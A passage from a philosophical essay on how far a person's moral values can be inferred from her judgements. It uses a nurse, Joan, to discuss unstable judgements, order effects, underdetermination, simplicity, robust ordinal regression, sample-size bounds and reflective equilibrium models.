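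If Joan were typical, a theory that always predicted her usual answer would still be wrong about one time in seven on the difficult pairs. An investigator who demanded better predictions would be fitting the theory to noise.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted statistical models to each participant's choices, and the models were about 90% accurate on average. That accuracy may not be enough to ascribe values to someone, because models of the same person differed between sessions. When the researchers fitted a separate model to each session and applied the models to every possible pair of patients, two models of the same person agreed on only about 80% of the pairs, compared with about 74% for models of two different people.

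Part of the disagreement comes from fitting models to so few choices. The researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed rule without error, and models of their separate sessions still agreed on only about 88% of pairs. Agreement was lower for real participants, so the researchers concluded that people change how they decide from one session to the next. That is plausible, but the simulated participants considered the patients' features in a strict order. A person who consistently weighed the features against each other might be harder to model, and could produce some of the same disagreement without changing how they decide.

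People's answers to other moral questions are similarly unstable. In a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, cited by Boerstler and colleagues, between 8% and 20% of participants changed their answer about whether someone should sacrifice some people to save others.

Predictions can also succeed by relying on influences the person would disown, such as the order in which they read two cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read two trolley cases in random order, one about diverting a boxcar and one about pushing or dropping someone. They rated diverting the boxcar at 3.2 on average when they read that case first, and at 4.2, slightly on the bad side of neutral, when they read it second. Among those who read about pushing, 24% rated pushing and diverting as equally bad if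 they read the diverting case first, and 45% did if they read it second.

The philosophers were no less affected than the other academics. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long to answer but were just as affected by the order. Among the 99 philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the two acts equally rose from 26% to 56%. This shift was larger than among the other philosophers, though the difference was not statistically significant.

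An investigator who knew the order of the cases could therefore predict these judgements better than one who knew only the cases. But hardly any philosopher would accept a principle that made the morality of diverting a trolley depend on what they had just read. Mikhail borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence, what a person knows, and performance, what they do on a given occasion. A tired speaker can garble a sentence and still know the grammatical rule. If order effects are errors of performance, the moral grammar may be stable despite them. It is hard to tell which answers are errors, because a theory that included the order effect would predict the answers better than one that left it out.

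### Showing the person the inference

The other test is endorsement, in which the investigator shows Joan the principle, the relevant facts and the verdict they imply, and asks whether she accepts the verdict. This can distinguish an order effect from a principle, since she can say that the order should not matter. If reflection creates commitments, her acceptance also does much to make the verdict hers.

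A person may reject a verdict that expresses her values because the argument is too long for her to follow, or because the conclusion sounds harsh when stated aloud, even though she acts on it every week. If values are like rules of grammar, her rejection would be only weak evidence against ascribing the commitment to her, because people often fail to recognise rules they follow.

The opposite error, accepting a verdict that does not express her values, may be more common than one would expect. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements on a nine-point scale. Some people rated general principles and others rated topical issues, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The researchers then asked them to read three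 of their answers aloud and explain them. By then, a hidden paper slip had come away from the page and exposed new wording that reversed two of the three statements. Someone who had agreed that such surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

Participants failed to correct more than half of the reversed answers, even though the researchers counted later reports that something had seemed wrong as corrections. At least one reversal was accepted by 69% of participants. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers, and they agreed unanimously that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their own stated view at least once. The undetected reversals moved answers by an average of 4.4 points, so these participants had not started near the middle of the scale.

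People have good reason to trust a form they filled in themselves, so accepting a reversed answer may reflect trust in the form more than the lack of an opinion. The arguments they gave are harder to explain this way. The endorsement test is at risk because an investigator who tells Joan "this follows from what you said" also gives her information about her own views, and she may then find reasons for the verdict whether or not she held it before.

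Later experiments suggest that such effects can last. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments in which people who came to hold false beliefs about their earlier answers changed their political attitudes. *The malleability of political attitudes*, Strandberg's doctoral dissertation, based on studies run close to real elections, found that the reasons people made up for the altered answers played an important part in the change. An investigator could therefore create the commitment that the test was meant to detect. Someone who thinks reflection creates commitments might not object to this in general, but here the new view rests on a mistake about what the person had said, and the person might well withdraw it on learning the truth.

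Context can also affect which general principles people endorse, although the evidence is mixed. In 2012 Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that 62% of philosophers endorsed the principle of double effect after reading the cases in one order and 46% after reading them in the other. The effect did not reappear in 2015, when the figures were 59% and 62%, but too few participants matched the original conditions for a proper comparison. The choice of example did affect philosophers' views of another principle, about harming one person to help several others. After reading about dropping someone, 32% said it was morally better to harm the one person face to face than in a less personal way, compared with 22% after reading about pushing someone.

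As a precaution, an investigator can ask Joan for her own verdict on the 20-year-old before telling her what the theory implies, and present the argument as a stranger's. On another day, they can show her an equally fluent argument for the opposite verdict. If she accepts both arguments, neither acceptance is good evidence of what she values.

### Filtering by confidence

Defenders of reflective equilibrium can reply that unstable judgements were never supposed to count. In Rechnitzer and Schmidt's summary of Rawls's conditions, a considered judgement is one the person makes with some confidence or can keep constant for a time. An investigator could discard or give less weight to judgements that fail this condition.

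The reply depends on measuring confidence, and people's own reports are a poor measure. Hall and colleagues found that people who said they held strong moral opinions were no more likely to notice when their answer had been reversed. An extreme rating of a particular statement was a better sign, but participants still missed 31% of reversals when they had chosen either end of the scale. Of the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, 40% said they had held a stable opinion on the trolley problem and double effect before the experiment, but the order of the cases affected them no less than the others. Asking someone the same question on several days, as Boerstler and colleagues did, is slower but does not depend on self-knowledge.

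Even a reliable filter would remove much of what the investigator needs. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's choices to estimate how strongly that person favoured one patient over the other. Among the difficult pairs, answers tended to be less stable when this preference was weaker. Carelessness does not seem to explain this, since people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. But close calls are also the most informative cases, because they show where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other. Discarding them would leave the pairs on which almost everyone agrees, which do little to distinguish one theory of Joan's values from another.

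Raz objects to excluding hesitant judgements because they too are part of a person's outlook, and his objection applies here. Rechnitzer and Schmidt quote an example from the philosopher Sem de Maagt. When most people regarded homosexuality as a sin, someone who disagreed might well have been unsure. A filter that excludes hesitant judgements would have removed that person's judgement and kept the confident prejudice. Rechnitzer and Schmidt add that several weakly held commitments can together outweigh a strong one, which cannot happen if the weak ones are excluded. They would admit any judgement that a person is willing to accept at least as a working hypothesis, and let confidence matter when the person decides what to revise. They leave open whether a filter might be useful when time is very short.

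Weighting follows their advice more closely than filtering does, and it seems better for inferring what someone values. If Joan chooses the same patient nine times out of ten in one pair and six times out of ten in another, both results can count, the first more heavily. But a low weight treats the six-to-four split as weak evidence of a preference, when it may be good evidence of indifference. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that some people may be indifferent between patients with similar claims, and so choose differently on different days without changing how they decide. If Joan is one of them, it is wrong to infer that she firmly prefers either patient, even the one she chose six times.

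## How many value systems a few judgements leave open

Joan's judgements may settle very little about other cases, even if she would repeat them on any day. We can see how little by holding her judgements fixed and counting the value systems that fit them. This requires an example much smaller than a waiting list.

### Eight kinds of act

Suppose the hospital asks Joan to help write a code of conduct for nurses. An act may deceive someone (D), harm someone (H), break a promise (B), or do any combination of these, and we assume that nothing else about it matters. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of act, including acts with none of the three features. Joan has judged three of them:

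- **D alone:** A nurse tells a patient that his paintings are lovely, though she thinks they are dreadful. Joan permits this.
- **H alone:** A nurse hurts a patient by tearing off a dressing to save time. Joan forbids this.
- **D and B:** A nurse promised to phone a patient's daughter, didn't bother, and claimed that the line was engaged. Nobody came to harm. Joan forbids this too.

A value system gives a verdict of permitted or forbidden on each of the eight kinds, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible systems. Systems with the same eight verdicts count as one, even if their reasons or wording differ. *Underdetermination in Science*, a book chapter on how evidence can fail to decide between theories, compares differences in wording to the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

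Joan's judgements fix the verdicts on three of the eight kinds of act. Each of the other five can be permitted or forbidden, so 2⁵ = 32 systems fit everything she has said. These 32 are the feasible set. One of the five is B alone, as when a nurse doesn't make the promised call and admits it. For every system that permits this, another forbids it and agrees on the other seven kinds, so 16 systems permit it and 16 forbid it. The same is true of the other four kinds, so we can't infer a verdict on any of the five. The strictest of the 32 systems permits only the fib about the paintings and forbids even acts with none of the three features. The most lenient permits even an act that deceives, harms and breaks a promise.

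Judging more kinds of act does not help settle the rest. With ten features there would be 1,024 kinds of act. If Joan judged 1,000 of them, 2²⁴ systems (about 16.8 million) would still fit, and they would split evenly on each of the remaining 24.

*7.6 Limitations*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, states the general result, the no-free-lunch theorem. For any two methods of predicting unseen cases, each does better than the other on equally many of the functions that fit the data, even if one method guesses at random. If every function is equally likely to be the true one, no method is better than any other. Poole and Mackworth conclude that a learner needs a bias as well as data, meaning a preference for some hypotheses over others that does not come from the data.

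### One assumption leaves two systems

Suppose we assume that a further wrong-making feature never makes a forbidden act permitted. If Joan forbids an act that harms someone, she also forbids one that harms and deceives. Only 20 of the 256 systems satisfy this assumption:

- 2 forbid everything or nothing.
- 7 forbid any act that has at least one feature from a list of one, two or three.
- 7 permit each feature on its own but forbid one, two or all three of the possible pairs.
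- 3 forbid one feature on its own, and the other two only when they occur together.
- 1 forbids only acts with all three features.

Two of the 20 fit Joan's judgements. One forbids harm or promise-breaking, and the other forbids harm or deceitful promise-breaking.

| Features of the act | Joan's judgement | Forbid harm or promise-breaking | Forbid harm or deceitful promise-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
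| none | not given | permitted | permitted |
| D | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| H | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| B | not given | **forbidden** | **permitted** |
| D, H | not given | forbidden | forbidden |
| D, B | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| H, B | not given | forbidden | forbidden |
| D, H, B | not given | forbidden | forbidden |

Four verdicts that Joan never stated now follow. She must permit acts with none of the features, because if she forbade them, she would also have to forbid the fib about the paintings. Since she forbids acts whose only feature is harm, she must also forbid the three other kinds of act that include harm. Her judgement about the phone call rules out a third system, which forbids harm and nothing else, but it adds no further verdicts.

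Only B is still open, but that means Joan's judgements still fit more than one value system. *Scientific Underdetermination and the Analogy to Ethics* compares this to scientists having data that fit rival theories. In Joan's case, we can easily settle B by asking her about the nurse who admits that she didn't phone.

The four inferred verdicts depend on the assumption as well as on Joan's three judgements, which implied none of them when all 256 systems were allowed. The assumption could be false of Joan. She may think it wrong to give a frightened child a painful injection while the child watches, but acceptable if the nurse distracts the child with a fib. Adding deception would then make a forbidden act permitted, and we would have inferred the wrong verdict on D and H. Moral particularists, such as the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, hold that a feature that counts against one act can count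 in favour of another.

We couldn't detect such an error from Joan's three judgements. If we asked her about D and H and she permitted it, none of the 20 systems would fit, and we would know that either the assumption or one of her answers was wrong. So it's worth asking a question or two about verdicts that the assumption would settle if it were true.

### Simplicity depends on the choice of words

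We could also settle B alone, without a further question, by assuming that we should prefer the simpler system, as Rawls preferred fewer principles. "Forbid harm or promise-breaking" includes two features and "forbid harm or deceitful promise-breaking" includes three, so we would choose the first and infer that Joan forbids breaking a promise openly.

But suppose the code's basic terms include "deceitful breach" and "open breach" instead of "promise-breaking". The first system becomes "forbid harm, deceitful breach or open breach", and the second becomes "forbid harm or deceitful breach". The second is now shorter, so we would infer that Joan permits breaking a promise openly, even though neither system's verdicts have changed.

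The reversal does not depend on the new vocabulary being more complicated. That vocabulary has four basic terms (deception, harm and two kinds of breach) and the old one had three, but we can get the same reversal with three. We can replace "promise-breaking" with "mixed", meaning that an act either deceives or breaks a promise, but not both. "Deception", "harm" and "mixed" can still describe all eight kinds of act. A deceitful breach is an act that deceives and is not mixed. Promise-breaking takes longer to describe, as an act that deceives and is not mixed, or is mixed and does not deceive. So the second system is again the shorter one.

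We also cannot dismiss "mixed" just because we had to define it. People who grew up with the word would have to define promise-breaking, and they could use the same formula: an act breaks a promise if it either deceives or is mixed, but not both.

Poole and Mackworth give a similar example with three true-or-false variables, x, y and z. They define new variables a, b and c, where a is true if an odd number of the old variables are true. Expressing this condition with x, y and z requires a large decision tree, while the new terms need only a. Conversely, y is simple in the old terms but complicated when expressed with a, b and c.

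The best-known case is Goodman's "grue". An object is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Until that date, every emerald examined is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined later. "Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a date. But if we define "bleen" by swapping green and blue in the definition of "grue", then an object is green if it is grue and examined before the date, or bleen and not examined before then. Which words seem contrived therefore depends on which pair we use to define the other.

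Goodman's answer was to rely on words that people have already used successfully in predictions. The philosopher Richard Swinburne pointed out that we can tell whether something is green without knowing the date, but not whether it is grue. That seems a fair complaint about "grue", but it does not apply to "mixed", because we can tell whether an act is mixed from the act itself.

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, gives a more general reply. If we can choose any vocabulary, we can make any theory perfectly simple by inventing a predicate that applies to things only in worlds where the theory is true, then stating the whole theory as "everything has this property". To prevent this, Lewis would compare how simple theories are only when their basic terms refer to natural properties, the ones that make things objectively alike.

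Lewis applies the same idea to what people want. He shows how to turn a reasonable account of someone's beliefs and desires into a perverse one that predicts exactly the same behaviour, for instance by supposing that they long for horrors in places they will never observe. Behaviour cannot rule out such accounts, so an interpreter has to presume that people want natural things. For example, we should assume that someone wants a long life, rather than that they want one only if they were born on a day other than Monday. People can have strange desires, but only if they say or think something that fits the strange reading better than the ordinary one.

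This is a good reason to reject "mixed", since a white lie and an openly broken promise have little in common. It is less help in choosing between Joan's two remaining systems. A deceitful breach is close to what people ordinarily call a betrayal, and "forbid harm or betrayal" is as short as "forbid harm or promise-breaking". Poole and Mackworth defend ordinary vocabulary by arguing that language has evolved to be useful, but ordinary language contains both words. Lewis's clearest examples of natural properties come from physics, and we can't use physics to judge whether betrayal is more natural than promise-breaking.

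It seems better to infer what Joan values by asking which features stand out to her. If she explains her verdict on the phone call by saying "she gave her word", she is probably thinking of the promise. If she says "she covered it up", the second system becomes more likely. Her explanations are therefore evidence about which vocabulary to use, although a theorist who is free to invent properties can still redescribe acts to fit any set of verdicts.

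### Necessary and possible preferences

An investigator can also do without a tie-breaker and infer only what every system in the feasible set implies. Researchers who study decisions with several criteria have developed this approach for comparisons between options and call it robust ordinal regression. In *Ordinal regression revisited*, Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008) ask a person to compare some of the options, then consider every value function that reproduces those comparisons. A value function gives each option a number, higher for better options.

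One option is necessarily preferred to another if every fitting value function rates it at least as highly. It is possibly preferred if at least one does. Earlier methods usually picked one fitting function, or a few, and used them to rank all the options. Greco and colleagues object that this choice is either arbitrary or left to the person, who would have to judge the shapes of mathematical curves. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) still uses these definitions of necessary and possible preference.

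Their method also needs an assumption, which is that value is additive. Each option gets a score on each criterion, the scores never fall as the criterion improves, and the total is their sum. Suppose two things matter to Joan when she allocates kidneys, the years a patient would gain and the years they have waited. Write u for the score for years gained and v for the score for years waited. She makes two comparisons:

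1. A patient who would gain 10 years and has waited 1 goes before one who would gain 5 and has waited 4.
2. A patient who would gain 15 years and has waited 4 goes before one who would gain 10 and has waited 6.

In symbols:

u(10) + v(1) > u(5) + v(4)

u(15) + v(4) > u(10) + v(6)

If we add the two inequalities and cancel u(10) and v(4), which appear on both sides, we get:

u(15) + v(1) > u(5) + v(6)

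So a patient who would gain 15 years and has waited 1 year goes before one who would gain 5 years and has waited 6 years. Joan has never compared these two patients, but every additive value function that fits her comparisons ranks them in this order, so the preference is necessary.

Other pairs stay open. Take a patient who would gain 10 years and has waited 1, and another who would gain 5 and has waited 6. Both of these sets of scores fit Joan's comparisons:

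| | u(5) | u(10) | u(15) | v(1) | v(4) | v(6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First value function | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second value function | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The first function puts the patient who would gain 10 years ahead, by 2 to 1, while the second puts the patient who has waited 6 years ahead, by 4 to 2. So each patient is possibly preferred to the other, and neither is necessarily preferred.

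A computer can check any pair of patients without listing the infinitely many value functions. It finds the smallest and largest differences that Joan's comparisons allow between the first patient's total and the second's, counting a difference as negative when the second total is higher. The first patient is necessarily preferred if the smallest difference is zero or more, and possibly preferred if the largest difference is zero or more.

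Before Joan has compared any patients, one is necessarily preferred to another only if they do at least as well on every criterion. Each comparison that this rule does not already settle adds at least one necessary preference and removes at least one possible preference, so the two lists converge. Greco and colleagues also let the person sort comparisons by confidence. The investigator works out the necessary preferences from the surest comparisons first, then adds the less certain ones. Joan's hesitant judgements can then add conclusions without weakening those that rest on her firm ones.

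Sometimes no value function fits all the person's comparisons. Greco and colleagues suggest this may be because the person's values are not additive, they made a mistake, their preferences are unstable, or they care about a criterion that the model leaves out. The investigator can tolerate a small total error, or find the smallest set of comparisons whose removal would restore the fit. If there are several such sets, the person has to choose which one to give up.

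The additive assumption rules out cases like the second system for nurses, where deception and promise-breaking are each permitted but their combination is forbidden because it is a betrayal. In *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions*, Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2023) let combinations of features have their own scores. With n features there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, and a model that scores all of them can fit any ranking. They therefore keep only the simplest models that fit the person's comparisons, and predict a preference only if all these models agree.

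A single comparison may leave more than one value system open. Suppose someone prefers an option with only feature A to an option with only feature B. This could be because A is good and B makes no difference, or because B is bad and A makes no difference. An option with both features is better than one with neither under the first explanation, but worse under the second. Each explanation needs a score for only one feature, so they are equally simple.

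Gilbert and colleagues consider several measures of simplicity, which can favour different models even when the vocabulary is fixed. One is the number of features and combinations that have scores. Joan's two systems for nurses would tie on this measure, since each has two items: harm and promise-breaking in the first, harm and deceitful promise-breaking in the second. The tie would leave no prediction about B alone. Another measure is the size of the largest combination. The first system is simpler on this measure because its items are single features, so the prediction is that Joan forbids B alone.

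A less cautious method, which Gilbert and colleagues attribute to Charnetski and Soland, predicts whichever preference holds under the larger share of the scores that fit the stated judgements. If Joan had judged only D alone and H alone, three of the 20 systems would remain, and two of them would forbid the unmade phone call with its false excuse, so the method would have predicted her view correctly. But it treats the remaining systems as equally likely, and her judgements do not show that they are.

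### Which question to ask next

Some questions the investigator could ask Joan next would narrow the feasible set more than others. The lecture notes *Concept Learning* recommend asking about a case that half of the remaining hypotheses classify one way and half the other, so that either answer eliminates half of them. If no case splits the set exactly in half, the investigator can choose the one that comes closest.

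For the 20 systems, the possible first questions split as follows:

| Features of the act | Systems that forbid it | Systems that permit it |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 19 |
| any one feature | 6 | 14 |
| any two features | 14 | 6 |
| all three features | 19 | 1 |

Asking about one or two features is certain to eliminate at least 6 systems, but asking about all three will probably eliminate only one.

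Joan first permitted D alone, which left 14 systems. The best second question would have been about D and H together or D and B together, since either pair splits the 14 into 8 and 6. She was instead asked about H alone, which 3 of the systems forbid and 11 permit. She forbade it, which eliminated 11 systems, but permitting it would have eliminated only 3. Her third answer left 2 systems, and asking about B alone would decide between them.

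A question can split the feasible set exactly in half without letting us infer the verdict on any other case. Without the assumption about wrong-making features, every question is like this, so Joan has to answer all eight. With the assumption, the number of questions depends on her values. Suppose she forbids any act with two or more features and permits the rest. Her verdict on any one of the six kinds of act with one or two features could change without violating the assumption, so we cannot infer it from the others and have to ask about all six. We can then infer the remaining two verdicts, on acts with no features and on acts with all three.

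This way of choosing questions also relies on accurate answers. *7.8 Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, from the same textbook as the no-free-lunch result, warns that one misclassified example can ruin everything learned. If Joan misunderstands the question about B alone and gives the wrong answer, we eliminate her true system and keep the other one. The remaining system fits all four of her answers, so we can't detect the mistake from them.

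The danger is greater with choices between patients. As we learn roughly where Joan switches from favouring years gained to favouring years waited, the comparisons that split the remaining value functions most evenly move closer to that point. She is likely to be nearly indifferent in those comparisons, and Boerstler and colleagues found that people answer such questions less consistently. An investigator should therefore ask the decisive questions more than once, on different days, before eliminating any value function.

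### How many examples are enough

Often the investigator cannot choose the questions and has only the judgements Joan happened to make. Mitchell, in slides for the textbook *Machine Learning*, says that learning from such examples assumes that a hypothesis that fits a large enough set of them will also do well on unseen examples. A standard result in learning theory gives the size the set must be.

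Suppose the cases Joan judges are drawn at random, and call a system bad if it disagrees with her on more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad system agrees with her on one random case with a probability below 1 − ε, and on all of m independent cases with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). If there are N possible systems, the probability that any bad one fits all m judgements is at most N × e^(−εm). To keep this below δ, it is enough to have:

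m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

If we want to be 95% sure (δ = 0.05) that every system that fits Joan's judgements agrees with her on at least 90% of cases (ε = 0.10), 86 judgements are enough for the 256 systems and 60 for the 20 systems. Both numbers are far larger than the eight kinds of act because random draws repeat kinds, and the bound has to hold however common each kind is.

The effect of the assumption is clearer with ten features. If every system is possible, N is 2¹⁰²⁴ and the bound requires 7,128 judgements, although Joan could settle every case by judging each of the 1,024 kinds of act once. If we assume that she forbids an act exactly when it has at least one feature from some list, there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible systems, one for each list, and 100 judgements are enough.

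These figures hold only if Joan answers without error, her true system is one of the N, and new cases come from the same source as the old ones, with each kind of act as common as before. Suppose Joan forbids openly broken promises, but they make up only 4% of the cases at the hospital. A system that permits them disagrees with her on 4% of cases, so it is not a bad system by our definition. There is about a 9% chance that 60 random cases would include no openly broken promise, and the system would then fit all her judgements. If the hospital later disciplines nurses who conceal their mistakes, more nurses will admit them, and openly broken promises might rise to 30% of cases. The system would then disagree with her on 30% of cases, even though neither its verdicts nor her values had changed.

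## Why the same starting judgements can end in different equilibria

The count of systems that fit Joan's judgements was based on her keeping all of those judgements. Reflective equilibrium lets her revise them, and different revisions can lead to different equilibria. Which one she reaches may depend on chance, how much weight she gives simplicity, the order in which she considers the cases, or her beliefs about other subjects.

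### Two theories that fit equally well

Case C in the model by Beisbart and colleagues starts with five judgements, s3 to s7, that are consistent with each other but support two incompatible rules. "Most years gained" implies three of the five, contradicts one and does not settle the other. So does "youngest first". The model therefore has two best end states:

| Sentence | Joan's starting view | End state with "most years gained" | End state with "youngest first" |
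|---|---|---|---|
| s1: whoever gains the most years goes first | none | accepts | rejects |
| s2: the youngest goes first | none | rejects | accepts |
| s3: of two 50-year-olds, the one who gains more goes first | accepts | accepts | no view |
| s4: a 60-year-old gaining twelve years goes before a 35-year-old gaining eight | accepts | accepts | **rejects** |
| s5: a 30-year-old gaining twenty-five years goes before a 70-year-old gaining six | accepts | accepts | accepts |
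| s6: a 20-year-old gaining five years goes before a 50-year-old gaining ten | accepts | **rejects** | accepts |
| s7: of two patients gaining ten years each, the younger goes first | accepts | no view | accepts |

In both end states, Joan keeps three of her judgements, reverses one and drops one, and both have a score of 0.992.

The first step determines which equilibrium Joan reaches. Two theories with two principles each tie for best, "youngest first" with s3 and "most years gained" with s7, so the model picks one at random. Suppose it picks "youngest first" with s3. Joan then reverses her judgement about the 60-year-old to match. Keeping s3 as a separate principle now reduces the theory's simplicity more than it improves its fit, so she removes it from the theory and then stops accepting it, without ever revisiting the random choice.

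The two end states agree only on s5, which Joan accepted from the start. If we infer only what holds in every best state, as Greco and colleagues do with value functions, we learn nothing new about her and have to withdraw four of the judgements she gave us.

Case D, in which Joan gave up only her judgement about equal gains, differs from case C only in that she starts by saying that the 20-year-old should not go before the 50-year-old. "Youngest first" would now make her reverse two judgements and drop a third. It scores 0.982, against 0.998 for "most years gained", so the tie in case C disappears. Because the example is symmetrical, reversing her judgement about the 60-year-old instead would have made "youngest first" the only winner. An investigator who finds a tie like this should ask Joan about those two pairs of patients again, on another day, before asking her anything new.

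### Different weights on fit and simplicity

Different weights can give different best states, even when each set of weights gives only one. With the original weights, Joan ends case D with no view on equal gains. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.20 for systematicity and 0.25 for faithfulness, her judgement that the younger patient should go first when the gains are equal survives as a second principle, because the theory with two principles scores 0.996 and the simpler one 0.995.

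Beisbart and colleagues describe several ways to choose the weights. Defenders of reflective equilibrium could argue that one narrow range is part of the method, or that the right weights depend on the topic. They could also leave the choice to the person, in which case an observer could infer a person's weights from how they have revised their views in the past. Beisbart and colleagues worry that leaving the choice to the person makes the method's advice seem arbitrary. That is a serious drawback in a method of justification, but it matters less to someone studying Joan. If she habitually gives up awkward exceptions to keep her rules simple, a good prediction should take that into account.

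Beisbart and colleagues prove that if two sets of weights produce the same best states, any weighted average of the two does too. An investigator who is unsure of Joan's weights can therefore try a few extreme combinations that are plausible for her. If they all lead to the same end state, the uncertainty doesn't affect the result.

### How often one start has several results

Freivogel used the same model to measure how common multiple equilibria are. He generated 13,000 random networks of arguments, each linking seven sentences and their negations, and chose two random sets of starting commitments for each network, giving 26,000 starting points. He counted only full equilibria. He used the same weights as in his trolley example, which he chose because they helped the process reach full equilibria.

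The model could reach at least one full equilibrium from 13,621 of the starting points. From 10,440 of these, or 77%, it could reach only one. From the other 3,181, it could reach two or more, and which one it reached depended on how it broke ties.

Agreement between different starting points was less common. In 2,444 of the networks, each of the two starting points led to exactly one full equilibrium, but both led to the same one in only 648 (27%). The process still made the commitments somewhat more compatible. Only 7% of the pairs of starting commitments were compatible, meaning someone could hold both sets without contradiction, compared with 31% of the pairs of end states.

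Freivogel tested some critics' claim that reflective equilibrium would let people justify almost anything by trying all 2,186 possible sets of starting commitments in each of 30 networks. A median of 870 starting points per network reached a full equilibrium, and they led to a median of only 22 different end states. Yet in every network, each sentence appeared in some end state and its negation in another, so a person could reach either verdict on any sentence by starting from suitable judgements. But the equilibria reachable from a single starting point included every sentence and its negation in only 8 of 30,879 runs.

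The number of end states depends on the weights, and a strong preference for simple theories reduces it. When Freivogel raised the weight of systematicity to 0.55, the median number of end states fell from 22 to 16. When he lowered it to 0.10 and set the weight of faithfulness to 0.44, the median rose to 55.

The 77% figure is the relevant one for Joan, who is one person with one set of judgements. It probably overstates how definite her values are, though, because it leaves out the 12,379 starting points that never led to a full equilibrium. Freivogel excludes them because he thinks a person's view is justified only in a full equilibrium, so failing to reach one should not count against the method. But someone who wants to know what Joan values cannot ignore the possibility that her reflection would not reach one.

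The networks are also very small. Freivogel mentions a detailed application of reflective equilibrium, with more than a hundred elements, to the precautionary principle, which says how to act when a danger is uncertain. A hundred sentences would allow 3¹⁰⁰ sets of commitments, about 5 followed by 47 zeros. He expects cases of that size to have more ties, and so more equilibria. This is uncertain because the model produces many exact ties by counting every judgement equally. If Joan were slightly surer about the 60-year-old than about the 20-year-old, case C would not be a tie. But she might not notice such a small difference, so near-ties could cause as much trouble in practice as exact ones.

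### The order in which cases come up

A person in Beisbart and colleagues' model considers every sentence at once, so the order of the cases cannot matter. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled people who meet cases one at a time. Each case is a list of yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, and it covers any case that differs from the central case in no more features than the tolerance allows.

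With n features there are 2ⁿ possible central cases. Each has n − 1 useful tolerances, excluding the two extremes that accept every case or none. That gives (n − 1) × 2ⁿ principles and the same number of possible equilibria, not counting the two in which the person accepts everything or nothing. The simulations used five features, so there were 4 × 32 = 128 of each.

Some cases come with an intuition that the person should accept or reject them, and the person uses the principle to decide the rest. If an intuition conflicts with the principle, the person can move the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition or postpone the case. A postponed case returns without its intuition, so everyone reaches an equilibrium eventually. Verdicts are final, so any later change to the principle has to be consistent with them.

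We can see why order matters by giving Joan a principle of this kind. Suppose she uses four features to decide who gets priority: being under 50, gaining at least ten years, having waited at least five years, and having children. Her central case is a patient with the first three features and no children, and she tolerates one difference. Three patients come up, all of whom have waited long enough and would gain enough years:

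- Ana is under 50 and has children.
- Ben is over 50 and has no children.
- Carl is over 50 and has children.

Joan has no intuition about Ana or Ben, but she feels sure that Carl should have priority.

If Joan sees Ana first, she gives Ana priority because Ana differs from the central case in only one feature. Carl differs in two, so Joan has to change the principle. She can include him without excluding Ana by making the central case a patient under 50 with children. Ben now differs in two features, so he doesn't get priority. But if Joan sees Ben first and then Carl, she makes the central case a patient over 50 without children, and Ana doesn't get priority.

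Joan's only intuition, about Carl, is the same in both orders. The results differ because she treats an early verdict as settled even though it came from a principle she later changed. If she had seen all three patients together, she could have chosen a central case that covers them all, a patient over 50 with children. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found a different kind of order effect, in which the first case changed how people rated the second.

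Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten people who did not communicate, and counted the different equilibria each group reached. Groups whose members had little in common reached close to ten. Starting from the same principle greatly reduced the divergence but did not eliminate it. When people had intuitions about more cases, they had to resolve conflicts more often, and their principles diverged more.

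Groups came close to full agreement only when their members shared all of the following:

- the starting principle
- the usual way of resolving conflicts
- a ranking of the features by importance
- the proportion of cases that came with intuitions
- the order of the cases

Even then, small random differences in how they resolved conflicts could lead them to different equilibria. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it would be extremely surprising if real people had this much in common. Simulated people who usually changed the tolerance agreed more often than those who usually moved the central case, because there are fewer tolerances to choose from. But some of them reduced the tolerance so far that no case qualified.

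Baumgaertner and Lassiter tested whether people would agree if their intuitions followed a pattern. In their test, a case could seem acceptable only if it had a certain feature. The pattern helped people agree only when they had intuitions about at most roughly a tenth of the cases.

The form of the principles may partly explain this. A central case with a tolerance treats all features alike, so it cannot express a rule that depends on one feature, such as "forbid any act that harms someone". For the code for nurses, which has three features, this form allows 16 principles, and only one of them forbids the acts Joan forbade and permits the fib she permitted. That principle forbids everything except the fib, including acts that involve no deception, harm or broken promise.

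### Why the two models give different impressions

Freivogel's results make reflective equilibrium look fairly stable, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter's make agreement look nearly impossible, partly because they count different things. Freivogel's 77% describes one person with one starting point, whereas Baumgaertner and Lassiter compare ten people. When Freivogel compares two starting points, he gets only 27%, and he expects agreement to become rarer as more starting points are added.

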